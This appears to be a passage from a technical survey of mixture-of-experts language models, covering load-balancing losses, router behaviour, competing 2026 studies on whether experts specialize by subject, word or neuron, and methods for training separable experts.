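Here $n$ is the number of experts, $f_i$ is the fraction of a batch's assignments that go to expert $i$, and $P_i$ is the average probability that the router gives expert $i$, computed from the scores of all the experts. Counting assignments is not differentiable, so the gradient passes only through $P_i$, where its size is $n f_i$. Training therefore pushes down each expert's probability in proportion to its share of assignments, regardless of whether it is the right expert for a token.

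Suppose a model has four experts, the data covers four subjects, and the router assigns each token to one expert with probability 1. If each subject has its own expert, a batch that contains only chemistry has $f = P = (1, 0, 0, 0)$, and the loss is $4 \times 1 = 4$. A batch with equal amounts of all four subjects has $f_i = P_i = \tfrac14$ for every expert, and the loss is $4 \times 4 \times \tfrac1{16} = 1$. The table adds two other ways to divide the work.

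| How the router divides the tokens | Batch with one subject | Batch with all four subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Each subject has its own expert | 4 | 1 |
| Each subject is spread evenly over the experts | 1 | 1 |
| One expert takes everything | 4 | 4 |

With one subject per batch, the load-balancing loss penalizes perfect division by subject exactly as much as total collapse. In a mixed batch, perfect division scores 1 and collapse scores worse, but spreading every subject evenly across the experts also scores 1. Any preference for specialists therefore has to come from the main loss. *Synergistic Intra- and Cross-Layer Regularization Losses for MoE Expert Specialization* (2026) proves that a router can balance its load perfectly among strongly distinct experts, so load balancing and specialization are compatible.

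The load-balancing loss has a minimum of 1 only when the router's average probabilities match the shares of tokens it sends to each expert. *Scaling Parameter and Context in Attention* (2026) shows that the loss then equals 1 plus the squared relative spread of the loads. When the two don't match, the loss can fall below 1, and *Hyperparameter Transfer with Mixture-of-Expert Layers* (2026) points out that balanced routing is not its global minimum. For example, suppose three of four tokens choose the first of two experts with a probability of 0.51, and the fourth chooses the second expert with near certainty. The loss is about 0.88, even though the load is uneven.

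### The batch over which engineers balance

One-subject batches can occur in practice because large training runs split each batch among many processors, and each processor handles a micro-batch of only a few sequences, often from the same source. *Demons in the Detail* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reported that most open-source training software computed the balancing loss separately for each micro-batch and then averaged the results. If four processors each hold text on a different subject, a router that divides work perfectly by subject has a loss of 4 on every processor, so the average is 4 even though the batch as a whole is balanced.

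The paper's solution is to add up the counts from all the processors before computing the loss, so that every processor uses $f_i = \tfrac14$ and the same division scores 1. This requires sending only one number per expert. The table shows the effect of balancing over more sequences at a time. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Total parameters | Training tokens | Sequences balanced together | Perplexity | GSM8K score |
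|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.4 billion | 120 billion | 4 → 512 | 8.17 → 8.04 | 13.6 → 15.3 |
| 3.4 billion | 400 billion | 4 → 512 | 7.35 → 7.20 | 21.3 → 25.4 |
| 15 billion | 400 billion | 16 → 512 | 5.78 → 5.60 | 48.1 → 54.3 |
| 43 billion | 120 billion | 8 → 128 | 5.86 → 5.78 | 42.1 → 46.3 |

A larger batch also gives a less noisy estimate of the loads, which might have explained the gains. To check, Qiu and colleagues computed the loads from a random sample of the whole batch's tokens that was no larger than a micro-batch. Perplexity was 8.041, almost the same as with the whole batch (8.038) and clearly better than with ordinary micro-batches (8.167). The gains therefore came mostly from the variety of the text rather than the number of tokens. Weakening the penalty on micro-batches lowered perplexity only to 8.154 at best.

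The experts' workloads changed too. No expert's selection frequency on code or mathematics exceeded 0.15 with micro-batch balancing, whereas many experts exceeded 0.2 on mathematics with whole-batch balancing. With whole-batch balancing, the router also often selected many of the same experts for related kinds of text, such as Chinese law and Chinese literature. These frequencies measure only how selectively the router uses the experts.

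The router settles early in training. Switching from micro-batch to whole-batch balancing after a tenth of the training gave the model only about half the improvement of using whole-batch balancing throughout, and switching halfway through gave about a third. Whole-batch balancing slowed the largest model's training by 5.8%, mostly because the load on individual processors became less even. Adding a very weak micro-batch penalty cut the slowdown to 2.6%.

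Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, confirmed that the batch is important in an experiment where they knew a good division of labour in advance. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, such as Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had 32 experts and used 4 per token, so every language could have four experts to itself. Across 98 configurations, the number of sequences balanced together mattered much more than the choice of balancing method. In models 35 times as large, trained on ordinary text, balancing over 64 sequences instead of 4 again lowered the loss, most of all on scientific papers and mathematics.

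They also built a reference router that sent tokens to their own language's experts by rule. It worked best when it applied the rule only to the half of tokens most typical of one language and let the model learn where to send the rest, which included digits, punctuation and names. At that setting it beat every learned router in the comparison, but applying the rule to every token gave worse results than learned routing. So training had missed a better division of labour, much as in the experiments of Mittal and colleagues, but that division did not strictly separate the languages, even though they share almost no characters.

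Some training systems cap the number of tokens that each expert can accept on a processor and skip any tokens over the cap, a common shortcut that cancels the benefit. In tests by Falke and colleagues, tight caps prevented specialization, and the best strategy under a cap was to balance strictly within each small batch.

A whole batch is still only a sample of the training data. Chen and colleagues instead keep a moving average $m_i$ of the router's probabilities over many batches, and their recommended version replaces $f_i$ in the loss with $\log m_i + 1$. If the experts have been used equally over the long run, this factor is about the same for all of them, so the loss puts almost no pressure on the router to spread the tokens of a single-subject batch across experts.

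### Balancing without an added loss

A balancing loss changes the router's weights and so competes with the main loss. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, instead give each expert a bias $b_i$, which the layer adds to the expert's score when it chooses the experts but leaves out when it computes their weights. After each batch, a simple rule adjusts the bias:

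$$b_i \leftarrow b_i + u\,\operatorname{sign}(\bar c - c_i)$$

Here $c_i$ is the number of tokens expert $i$ received, $\bar c$ is the average over the experts, and $u$ is a small step such as 0.001. The adjustment makes an overloaded expert slightly less likely to be chosen next time and needs no gradient. In a 3-billion-parameter model, the busiest expert received 52% more tokens than an even share with a balancing loss, but only 4% more with biases, and perplexity improved from 7.97 to 7.92.

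The improvement in perplexity may come more from balancing over more sequences than from the method used. Qiu and colleagues found that the bias method's perplexity was also much higher when it balanced over 4 sequences (8.52) than over 512 (8.08), and at 512 it was no better than the balancing loss (8.04). Falke and colleagues found the two methods about equal when they balanced over the same number of sequences. According to *Seeing but Not Thinking* (2026), Qwen3 uses a whole-batch loss, while DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-VL use biases.

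A third approach lets each expert choose its tokens, which guarantees an equal load. But whether an expert takes a token then depends on later tokens, which a language model is supposed to predict. Wang, Gao and colleagues calculate that in a nine-layer model with 16 experts, the assignments could leak 50 bits per token, enough to identify the next token.

Biases and balancing losses affect specialization differently. Hou and Yurtsever measured how much the choice of expert reveals about which of seven sources a token came from, on a scale from 0 to 1.95. They trained an existing model further, first on mixed text and then on code alone. The last column compares the busiest expert's load on code with an even share.

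| Balancing method | Information after mixed text | Information after code | Busiest expert's load |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.146 | 0.143 | 6.7 times |
| Added loss | 0.135 | 0.114 | 5.4 times |
| Bias | 0.145 | 0.077 | 1.5 times |
| Bias, switched off for the test | 0.147 | 0.125 | 5.6 times |

The bias removed almost no specialization on mixed text but about half on code, as expected, because balancing a single subject means spreading it over all the experts. Much of the lost specialization returned when the researchers switched the bias off, so the router's weights had retained most of it and the bias had been overriding them. Perplexity on code also improved slightly, from 2.24 to 2.20, but the load became uneven again. In the table, the added loss removed less specialization than the bias only because it balanced the load so little. A stronger version removed more than the bias did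 and still balanced the load less well.

Using a balancing bias while training on code also made the model forget more. Its perplexity on the earlier mixed text was 6.28, compared with 6.07 without balancing. Hou and Yurtsever suspect that the bias sent code to experts that had specialized in other subjects and overwrote what they had learned, though they did not test this directly. All the values in the table are small compared with the maximum of 1.95, so even the most specialized of these routers separated the sources only weakly.

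### What the router can tell apart

Balancing determines how evenly a router spreads tokens, but which tokens end up together depends on the hidden states. In *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026) start from the fact that the router is only a matrix. The scores of two tokens differ by $W(h_i - h_j)$, so if their hidden states are close together, their scores must be too. Their more precise version is

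$$\|Wh_i - Wh_j\| \le \|W\Pi\|\,\|\Pi(h_i-h_j)\| + \|W(I-\Pi)(h_i-h_j)\|$$

where $\Pi$ keeps only the directions in which hidden states vary most. The inequality holds for any linear router. The useful conclusion, that closeness in the main directions is enough, also requires the last term to be small, which means that those directions must capture nearly all the variation.

In five trained models, tokens with similar hidden states got similar scores, but so did some tokens with different hidden states. The paper's abstract describes similarity of hidden states as both necessary and sufficient to explain similar use of experts, but these measurements support only sufficiency. Similar scores also don't guarantee identical choices, because two experts can be nearly tied. In one test, discarding the 848 least important of 2,048 directions changed the sixth-ranked expert for more than 40% of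 the tokens.

On this account, a router can send medical and legal tokens to different experts only if earlier layers already represent them differently in a way a matrix can separate. Specialization is then a property of the whole network's representations, which joint training also shapes, rather than of the router alone.

A second result concerns balancing. Suppose every hidden state in a batch is the sum of a shared part $\mu$ and an individual part $\xi_i$:

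$$h_i = \mu + \xi_i$$

For small scores $z$, the function that converts the scores of $n$ experts into probabilities is almost linear, $\operatorname{softmax}(z) \approx \tfrac1n + \tfrac1n(z - \bar z)$, where $\bar z$ is the average score. If the individual parts average out to zero, the average probabilities depend only on $\mu$, and their squared distance from an even split is about

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\big\|W\mu - \overline{W\mu}\,\mathbf 1\big\|^2$$

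where $\overline{W\mu}$ is the average entry of $W\mu$ and $\mathbf 1$ is a list of ones. This is zero only when the shared part raises every expert's score by the same amount, in which case it has no influence on the choice. Balancing therefore trains the router to ignore whatever the tokens in a batch have in common.

That could explain what Qiu and colleagues observed. In a batch of pure code, the shared part includes the features that mark the text as code, so balancing suppresses them. In a mixed batch, those features distinguish some tokens from others, so they belong to the individual parts and balancing does not suppress them.

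The proof assumes small scores and individual parts that average out, replaces the usual loss with the squared distance above, and considers a router trained for balance alone. Because these are strong simplifications, Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick expect real training to show the effect only partially. They found signs of it in gpt-oss-20b, a model trained with a balancing loss. In its deeper layers, the hidden states grew more alike but the router's scores did not, because the router responded less to the shared direction. Two models balanced by biases did not show this pattern, but they were also trained with a different optimizer (the rule that turns gradients into parameter updates), so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss.

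They also tested whether people can make sense of the patterns. They recorded which experts in three mixture-of-experts models were activated by solutions that 60 models had written to 30 problems from a mathematics competition. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the use. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was about 60% for solutions to the same problem by different models, and also for solutions to different problems by the same model. It was much higher for two solutions to the same problem by the same model.

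The author of a solution evidently affected the choice of experts about as much as the problem did. This is compatible with division by subject, because every text was about competition mathematics. In the same study, a passage of mathematics and a passage of general web text tended to have less similar hidden states than two passages of the same kind, and passages with less similar hidden states tended to use less similar experts.

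Measuring specialization only on prompts can miss differences that appear when a model generates text. In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, a difficult exam question and a passage about the history of Wimbledon activated nearly the same experts while the model was reading them. The patterns diverged once it began to write. Removing 20 of the 32 experts in the last two layers raised the loss on prompts by less than 10%, but raised it substantially on the answers.

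### Routing by gradient instead of by load

Balanced load is weak evidence of specialization, so a router could be trained on a different signal. *Routing in Gradient Space* (Li, Du and colleagues, September 2026) points out that a router choosing experts at random would balance their load in the long run, but its choices would carry no information about the task. The paper proposes grouping training examples that would change an expert in similar ways.

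For each small group of examples $m$, their method records the gradient $g_m$ that the group produces for the experts' parameters. Let $p_{mk}$ be the probability that the router assigns group $m$ to expert $k$, and let $d_k$ be the sum of these probabilities. The router then receives a reward for

$$\sum_k \frac{\big\|\sum_m p_{mk}\,g_m\big\|^2}{d_k + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Gradients that point the same way add up to a long vector, while conflicting ones cancel. Take three gradients of length 1, where the first two have an inner product of 0.9 (they nearly agree) and the other pairs have 0.2. Putting the first two together and the third by itself scores 2.9, and either of the other ways to fill two experts scores 2.2. A stop-gradient on $g_m$ avoids the need to compute second derivatives, and another on the router's inputs keeps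 the reward from training anything except the router.

Tests of the method used eight experts on mixtures of five to eight text-classification tasks. The table gives averages for two language models whose original parameters stayed frozen. Purity is the share of an expert's training signal that comes from its main task. The last column counts the experts that received at least half the load they would get if work were divided evenly.

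| Router training | Accuracy | Purity | Experts in regular use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task loss only | 75.9% | 0.44 | 52% |
| With a load-balancing loss | 75.7% | 0.44 | 75% |
| With a penalty for conflicting gradients | 74.4% | 0.42 | 97% |
| With the gradient-alignment reward | 77.0% | 0.56 | 62% |

The load-balancing loss increased the number of experts used without making them more specialized, and the most even division of work was the least accurate of the four. The new method improved accuracy by about one percentage point over the task loss alone, and the gain was similar in models whose other parameters were also trainable. It also made collapse less frequent. In a version with one expert per example, routing concentrated on a single expert in 1 of 25 runs with the new method, compared with 17 of 25 with the task loss alone.

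Li and colleagues only fine-tuned existing models to classify English text, so it is unknown whether their method works when a large model is trained from scratch. They also formed each group from examples of a single task, so the router learned from training signals already sorted by task labels, which ordinary training text lacks. Purity measures which tasks train an expert, so it is not evidence of stand-alone use or containment.

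## What experts in large language models specialize in

Researchers who examine trained mixture-of-experts models disagree about what the experts specialize in. Some report experts for subjects such as mathematics or law. Others report experts for particular words or grammatical roles, or a few generalists that handle much of the processing on every subject. The choice of model can't explain all of the disagreement, because the five main studies from 2026 all include the same small open model, OLMoE. The researchers differ more in which tokens they count and what they accept as evidence that an expert is specialized.

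### The first reports

Mixtral, described in a 2024 report from Mistral AI, has eight experts in each layer and uses two of them for each token. Its developers found no "obvious patterns in the assignment of experts based on the topic" (quoted in *RouterInterp*, Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde, 2026). The report on OLMoE, which has 64 experts per layer and uses eight per token, suggested the opposite. *The Expert Strikes Back* (Herbst, Wermter and Lee, 2026) lists it among the works that describe experts as specialists in broad domains such as biology or coding, and lists the Mixtral report among those that tie routing to syntax and individual words.

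Part of the reason may be that Mixtral has only eight experts to cover everything. Herbst and colleagues found a related pattern when they trained simple classifiers to detect 58 concepts, including parts of speech and features of code, from the activity of a few neurons. One neuron inside an expert was often enough, whereas models without experts usually needed several. The advantage was smaller in Mixtral, which uses 2 of its 8 experts for each token, than in Qwen3-30B-A3B, which uses 8 of 128. But the researchers picked the best expert in the best layer for each concept, so the result shows that some expert has a neuron for a given part of speech, not that the router sends all words of that kind to one expert.

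### A few experts that serve every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, argue that a "standing committee" of experts dominates the routing whatever the subject. They tested OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. For each domain and layer, they averaged the router's weights and listed the top experts, as many as the model uses per token. The average overlap between the lists for different domains (shared experts as a fraction of all the experts on either list) was about 0.87 in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts would score 0.78, so the lists were nearly identical.

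An expert joins the committee if it ranks in the top $k$ in more than 80% of the domains and no other candidate beats it on both average rank and consistency. Committees had one to five members. In one late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the committee's four experts, out of 64, received 70.5% of the routing weight, even though the model also has two shared experts meant to free the others to specialize. OLMoE's committees received between 15% and 44%.

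Experts in the committee tended to process words such as "the", "in", "which" and "suppose", while technical terms were spread over many other experts. So even on this account, some experts outside the committee may be specialists.

A simpler explanation for the near-identical lists may be that, by default, the researchers recorded the routing only at the last token of each prompt, and multiple-choice prompts often end with the same words whatever the subject. When they repeated the analysis on DeepSeek-V2-Lite with web text in ten languages, they again found small committees, with 12% to 66% of the weight, but the members were mostly different. In the 14 layers for which the paper lists both committees, the two share one expert in eight layers and none in the other six. That is more overlap than chance would produce (about one shared expert in total), but it is small enough to suggest that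 membership depends heavily on the kind of text.

When Wang, Xu and colleagues suppressed the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the share of correct answers fell from 39% to between 3% and 12% in the layers they highlight, and the model often gave no answer. They did not suppress experts outside the committee that are used just as much, so the damage may reflect how much the model uses the committee's experts rather than anything special about what those experts do.

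### Experts with several unrelated jobs

Lasy and colleagues argue that text contains far more topics and constructions than a layer has experts, so every expert has to handle many of them. An expert could handle related ones, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, or an unrelated assortment, which they call superposed specialization.

To find out what each expert responds to, they used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite a model's hidden state as a short list of active features from a large dictionary. Many of these features correspond to recognizable concepts. The next step was to estimate how much each feature helps an expert to be chosen. Let $g_i$ be the router's score for expert $i$, and let $\tau_i$ be the $k$-th highest score among the other experts. The router chooses expert $i$ when the margin $m_i = g_i - \tau_i$ is positive. If a feature has activity $z_f$ and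 adds to the hidden state $h$ in the direction $d_f$, its contribution to the margin is approximately

$$c_{if} = z_f\, d_f^{\top}\,\nabla_h m_i$$

For each expert, Lasy and colleagues took the 20 features that best predicted its selection. A language model described each feature in words, and an algorithm sorted the descriptions into about 50 clusters by meaning. If an expert served one coherent topic, they reasoned, all 20 features would fall into one cluster. Features scattered at random would occupy about

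$$50\left(1 - \left(\tfrac{49}{50}\right)^{20}\right) \approx 16.6$$

clusters. The average was 11.3 in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE, in the deepest layer tested in each model.

An expert's features are therefore only slightly more closely related than a random collection. But expecting them all to fall in one cluster is a demanding standard, because with 50 clusters, even a purely medical expert might have features in separate clusters for anatomy, diseases and procedures. The individual descriptions are better evidence that experts mix unrelated topics. One expert responded to spices and herbs as well as C/C++ preprocessor directives, and another to both medical conditions and electronic components.

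Individual words explain a good deal of the routing in OLMoE but much less in gpt-oss-20b, where context matters more. In OLMoE, predictions of routing from the current token alone had an F1 score of 0.56, compared with 0.74 for predictions from the same features. In gpt-oss-20b, the scores were 0.30 and 0.73.

Lasy and colleagues suggest two reasons why one expert handles unrelated topics. Topics that rarely occur together can use the same neurons without interfering with each other, so combining them in one expert may be efficient. Load balancing over small batches also pushes tokens on the same subject toward different experts. Both explanations are plausible, but the researchers did not train models to test them.

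### Experts as narrow task specialists

Herbst and colleagues concluded that experts perform specific linguistic or semantic tasks. For each expert, they collected the 20 passages in which it had the largest effect on the hidden state, measured as the size of its output multiplied by the router's weight. A language model then wrote a one-sentence label for the expert. The table gives examples.

| Expert | What the label describes |
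|---|---|
| OLMoE, layer 1 | Endings of chemical and biological terms, such as "-amine" |
| OLMoE, layer 4 | Patent and legal citations |
| ERNIE-4.5, layer 15 | Continuations after joining words such as "and" |
| OLMoE, layer 15 | Closing brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language |
| Qwen3, layer 44 | Provinces, counties and districts of Iran |

A second language model used the labels to predict whether new passages, half of which had activated the expert, were ones that activated it. Most labels had an F1 score above 0.8.

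The researchers also wrote sentences to test the labels of 30 OLMoE experts. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the word "the" should activate an expert for idioms, which should then promote "room". In most cases, the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the expected word. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. That comparison adds little, since OLMoE leaves out 56 of its 64 experts, or 87.5%, for any token. The main evidence that the labels describe something the experts do comes from the sentences written for each expert.

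The labels may not describe most of what the experts do. Lasy and colleagues tried the same labelling method on a broader sample of tokens, and its average F1 score was 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. For 19% of OLMoE's experts, the label was so narrow that it scored zero. Their own method, which describes several features for each expert, scored 0.49 and 0.60 on the same two models.

The gap between these scores and those of Herbst and colleagues partly reflects a harder test. When half the passages are positive, always answering "yes" gives an F1 score of 0.67. Lasy and colleagues used 15% positive passages, for which the same strategy scores 0.26, and they accepted fewer loose matches. The choice of passages also matters, because an expert that has its largest effect when closing LaTeX brackets may still process mostly other tokens.

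Herbst and colleagues offer a second argument against the idea that experts specialize in broad subjects. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 groups of related tokens and measured how far each expert differed from the average for its layer. Experts looked more specialized with 5,000 narrow groups than with 10 broad ones, especially in their outputs in late layers. This is weak evidence, because dividing tokens more finely tends to raise such a score anyway, and cannot lower it if every narrow group lies inside one broad group.

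### Experts for subjects and languages

Do, Le and Tran (2026), in *Do Domain-specific Experts exist in MoE-based LLMs?*, answer their title's question with a yes, for ten models of 3.8 billion to 120 billion parameters. They first identify the tokens in a question that most affect the model's loss, which they call domain-specific tokens. Each expert $e$ then receives a score for a domain $D$:

$$s(e) = P(e \mid D)\,\big[P(\text{specific} \mid e) - P(\text{common} \mid e)\big]$$

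An expert scores highly for a domain if the router uses it often there and sends it mostly influential tokens. Do and colleagues tripled the router's weight for the top-scoring expert and tested the models on a sample of mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. All ten models improved, by 3% to 45%.

These gains don't show that the expert specializes in mathematics. The score doesn't compare mathematics with other subjects, so an expert used just as much for history questions could still rank highest. The main test also doesn't compare the expert with a randomly chosen one.

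Some of the paper's other results suggest that the gains have a different cause. On biology questions, gpt-oss-20b's score rose from 76.4% to 78.7% when the researchers multiplied the weights of 20 supposed biology experts by five. But cutting those weights to a tenth also raised the score slightly, to 77.0%. In chemistry, the paper's method raised gpt-oss-120b's score from 50.2% to 79.2%, but ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 79.8%, and a method aimed at "thinking" experts raised it to 78.0%. Because three such different changes had nearly the same effect, the original model was probably getting questions wrong for some reason other than a lack of chemistry knowledge.

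According to Do and colleagues, *MoE Lens* (2025) found that models rely on a small subset of specialized experts in each domain, and that the top-weighted expert's output is close to the combined output of all the selected experts. This fits the concentration that Wang, Xu and colleagues measured, but the same expert can dominate in many subjects.

According to Lasy and colleagues, a 2026 study by Bandarkar and others found that some multilingual models have experts that respond preferentially to particular languages. *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) takes the experts that the router chooses most often for each language and classifies each one as exclusive if one language dominates its use, or shared otherwise. This classification compares only languages, so an "exclusive" Spanish expert could still process a lot of computer code or arithmetic.

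### Specialized neurons inside mixed experts

An expert is itself a network with many neurons (1,024 in OLMoE), so it can contain parts of several specialties. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, used this to reconcile the competing accounts. In six models, they measured the importance of each neuron $i$ for a kind of text:

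$$I_i = \|w_i\|\,\sqrt{\sum_t \big(p(t)\,a_i(t)\big)^2}$$

Here $a_i(t)$ is the neuron's activity on token $t$, $p(t)$ is the router's weight for its expert (zero if the router chose other experts), and $w_i$ holds the weights through which the neuron affects the output.

The researchers compared nine kinds of text: code, plus free-form and multiple-choice versions of chat, mathematics, medicine and Chinese. For each kind, they selected the most important 6.25% of the neurons in every layer. Two samples of the same kind shared 58% to 74% of these neurons, depending on the model, while samples of different kinds shared 15% to 24%. Random selection would give about 6%.

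Even when two kinds of text use the same expert, they draw on partly different neurons within it, so routing alone doesn't explain the low overlap between them. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, that overlap was 16%, but it would have been about 29% if the neurons inside each expert had the same order of importance for every kind of text.

However, the specialized neurons are spread unevenly across the experts. Zhou and colleagues identified the experts with a disproportionate number of neurons selected for only one kind of text, then measured how often the router chose those experts for new samples. The table gives averages over all nine kinds of text.

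| Model | These experts as a share of all experts | Share of routing, matching text | Share of routing, other text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 40% | 14% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 36% | 16% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 32% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 31% | 12% |
| OLMoE | 17% | 30% | 17% |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 23% | 27% | 23% |

In most of the models, the router is mildly selective in how it uses these experts. It uses them clearly more often for matching text than for other text, but it sends at least 60% of the matching text's work to other experts. For all other text, it uses them at roughly the rate expected from their number.

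To test whether the differences merely reflect vocabulary, Zhou and colleagues also repeated the comparison on the few tokens that occurred in every sample, such as very common words. Different kinds of text then shared more neurons, up to 48% in OLMoE, so part of the organization depends on the word. But the gap in overlap between matching and different kinds of text kept 74% to 91% of its original size, which means the same word activates different neurons in a medical passage than in a mathematical one.

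### Why the answers differ

The studies drew their conclusions from different tokens, as well as from different units within the model.

| Study | What it examined | Tokens behind the main result |
|---|---|---|
| Wang, Xu and colleagues | Small groups of experts | The last token of exam questions |
| Lasy and colleagues | The features that predict each expert's selection | A broad sample of general text |
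| Herbst and colleagues | Single experts | Passages where the expert had its largest effect |
| Do and colleagues | One or more top-ranked experts | The most influential tokens in exam questions |
| Zhou and colleagues | Neurons, then the experts that hold them | All tokens in nine kinds of text |

Most of the findings are compatible. A layer can have a few frequently used, general-purpose experts that process common words, while its other experts each contain neurons for several specialties. One of those other experts might have its largest effect on legal citations but be used mostly for unrelated things. A group of experts can also be distinctive for a subject even if none of them is used only for that subject, so analyzing groups may reveal specialization that analyzing single experts misses.

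Studies disagree about how much the subject matters. Wang, Xu and colleagues found nearly the same top experts for every domain in OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, while Zhou and colleagues found clear preferences in both. Zhou and colleagues' results are the better guide to ordinary text because they counted every token. But their categories are also further apart. Code and Chinese differ far more than English exam questions on law and biology do, so subjects within one language may well be less separate than the table of routing shares suggests. Lasy and colleagues report that routing across the sources in the Pile, a large text collection, stays close to each source's share of the collection, which also suggests weaker preferences.

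The format of a prompt can be mistaken for subject specialization or hide it. Zhou and colleagues found that, within a single subject, free-form and multiple-choice text shared only about 35% of their important neurons, compared with 61% to 67% for two samples in the same format. An analysis based on exam questions therefore partly measures how a model handles the exam format. Nearly all of this evidence also comes from models processing existing text, and routing can differ when they generate text.

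Specialization also varies with depth. Herbst and colleagues found that OLMoE's router sorts tokens by kind in early layers and more strongly in middle layers, but the experts' outputs become highly distinctive only in late layers. Their method for reading outputs is unreliable in early layers, so they may have missed some early specialization. Lasy and colleagues' cluster counts come from a single late layer in each model and may not hold in other layers.

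Finally, the models vary in their number of experts, their training data and their load balancing, and none of the five studies trained models that differed in only one of these. Zhou and colleagues tracked how the division of labour develops in OLMoE. Between neighbouring checkpoints in its initial training, the ranking of experts by importance hardly changed (a correlation of 0.99), while the ranking of neurons changed more (0.94). Over the whole run, the correlation for neurons fell to 0.34. Much of the reorganization took place inside experts, so a study of routing would not reveal it. Later training changed the rankings little, apart from a noticeable shift during the first round of fine-tuning on example answers.

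### Why a preferred expert is not a contained one

Even if the router is much more likely to choose an expert for tokens from one subject, most of the tokens that expert processes may come from other subjects. Suppose mathematics makes up 5% of the text, and the router chooses an expert for 60% of mathematical tokens and 6% of other tokens. Out of 1,000 tokens, the expert processes 30 mathematical ones and 57 others, so about two-thirds of the tokens it processes are not mathematical.

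Lasy and colleagues argue that several findings that seem to reveal specialists show only that certain experts take part in a task or behaviour, not that they do nothing else. In one study they cite, a model kept most of its coding ability after losing half its experts. In another, removing a few experts switched off a model's refusals of unsafe requests. Keeping only the experts used most for a subject can also considerably reduce accuracy on that subject.

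Removing neurons can destroy a model's ability in one domain without showing that those neurons serve only that domain. When Zhou and colleagues removed the 10% of expert neurons that mattered most for code, all six models scored between 0% and 0.4% on two programming tests. Removing a random 10% lowered scores by at most 16 percentage points on any test, so the models plainly needed the code neurons to write programs. But the researchers tested each damaged model only on tasks from the targeted domain, so they did not establish whether it could still do mathematics or hold a conversation. The removal likely did considerable damage in other domains too, because they did not spare neurons that also mattered for other kinds of text. In the smaller sets used for the overlap comparison, 60% to 72% of the neurons selected for one kind of text were also selected for at least one other, which was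 sometimes the same subject in a different format.

The researchers also did not retrain the damaged models to see how quickly they would relearn to program. Much of what a model needs for programming could remain outside the experts, because every token passes through the same attention layers whichever experts the router selects. Those layers learn from all the training data, including code and medicine, and removing an expert leaves them intact.

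## Training experts that can be separated and recombined

Ordinary mixture-of-experts training does not optimize small groups of experts to work well without the rest. Researchers have tried two ways to make experts separable. Some train specialists separately, each on its own subject, and then join them. Others train all the experts together but restrict which of them can process the same document, and let the subjects emerge during training. Both methods have had some success at producing experts that can be used without the rest, but few of the studies tested containment.

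### Merging specialists and training the result

Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, made three copies of Llama-2 7B, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained them separately, one on mathematics, one on computer code and one on Wikipedia. They then combined the copies and the original into a single model. Each layer of a language model has an attention part and a feedforward part, which processes each token by itself. In each layer, the four models' feedforward parts became the experts of a mixture layer, with the original's serving as a generalist. The researchers averaged the attention parts, assuming these are less specialized, and added a new router that chooses two experts per token. Finally, they trained the whole model on all the subjects for another 80 billion tokens.

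The combined model averaged 47.9 across a range of tests, compared with 44.5 for a single ordinary model trained on the same data. But a mixture whose experts started as four identical copies of Llama-2 scored 47.3 with slightly more computation, so starting from specialists helped only a little.

During joint training, the router's use of the specialists depended heavily on load balancing. Without it, the router relied on the mathematics expert for every subject. It hardly used the code expert, even on programming tests, although that expert had come from a model trained on 210 billion tokens of mostly code. With load balancing, the router used the code expert most for both programming and mathematics. It sent general knowledge questions mostly to the Wikipedia expert. For school word problems it used mainly the code expert and the generalist, while for harder mathematics it relied more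 on the mathematics expert. Sukhbaatar and colleagues conclude from this selective use that specialization "partially remains".

The code expert was probably neglected partly because the specialists' skills overlapped from the beginning. Before the merger, the mathematics model solved 25.0% of the problems in HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 31.7% for the code model and 12.8% for the original Llama-2. A router that already favours the mathematics expert loses little by also using it for code, and the neglected code expert then stops learning.

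In a shorter run of 10 billion tokens without load balancing, Sukhbaatar and colleagues froze the experts during joint training and let only the router and the other layers learn. The average score was 34.7, against 34.6 when the experts could learn too. They infer that the experts already had the knowledge they needed, and that joint training mostly taught the rest of the model to use them. This is plausible, but similar scores don't establish that the unfrozen experts kept their original abilities, and nobody tested those experts individually after joint training.

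### Giving experts a role before joint training

Two later projects assigned roles more deliberately, and the roles lasted better. In *Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners*, AlKhamissi, De Sabbata and colleagues (2025) divided the layers of a trained language model into four experts modelled on networks in the human brain, including ones for language, logic and social reasoning. They first trained the experts for these roles, then trained the model as a whole.

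According to *Reasoning with Brain-Like Specialization*, a summary from the researchers' lab, removing an expert from the finished model selectively impairs performance in that expert's domain, and steering tokens toward an expert changes the model's output accordingly. These results are better evidence than routing frequencies because they concern what the model can do. AlKhamissi and colleagues report that they also used tests neuroscientists use to locate functions in the brain. The language test picked out units in the language expert, and the test for demanding reasoning mainly picked out the logic expert. The test for reasoning about other people's thoughts did not pick out the social expert, which they think is probably because the test used too little data.

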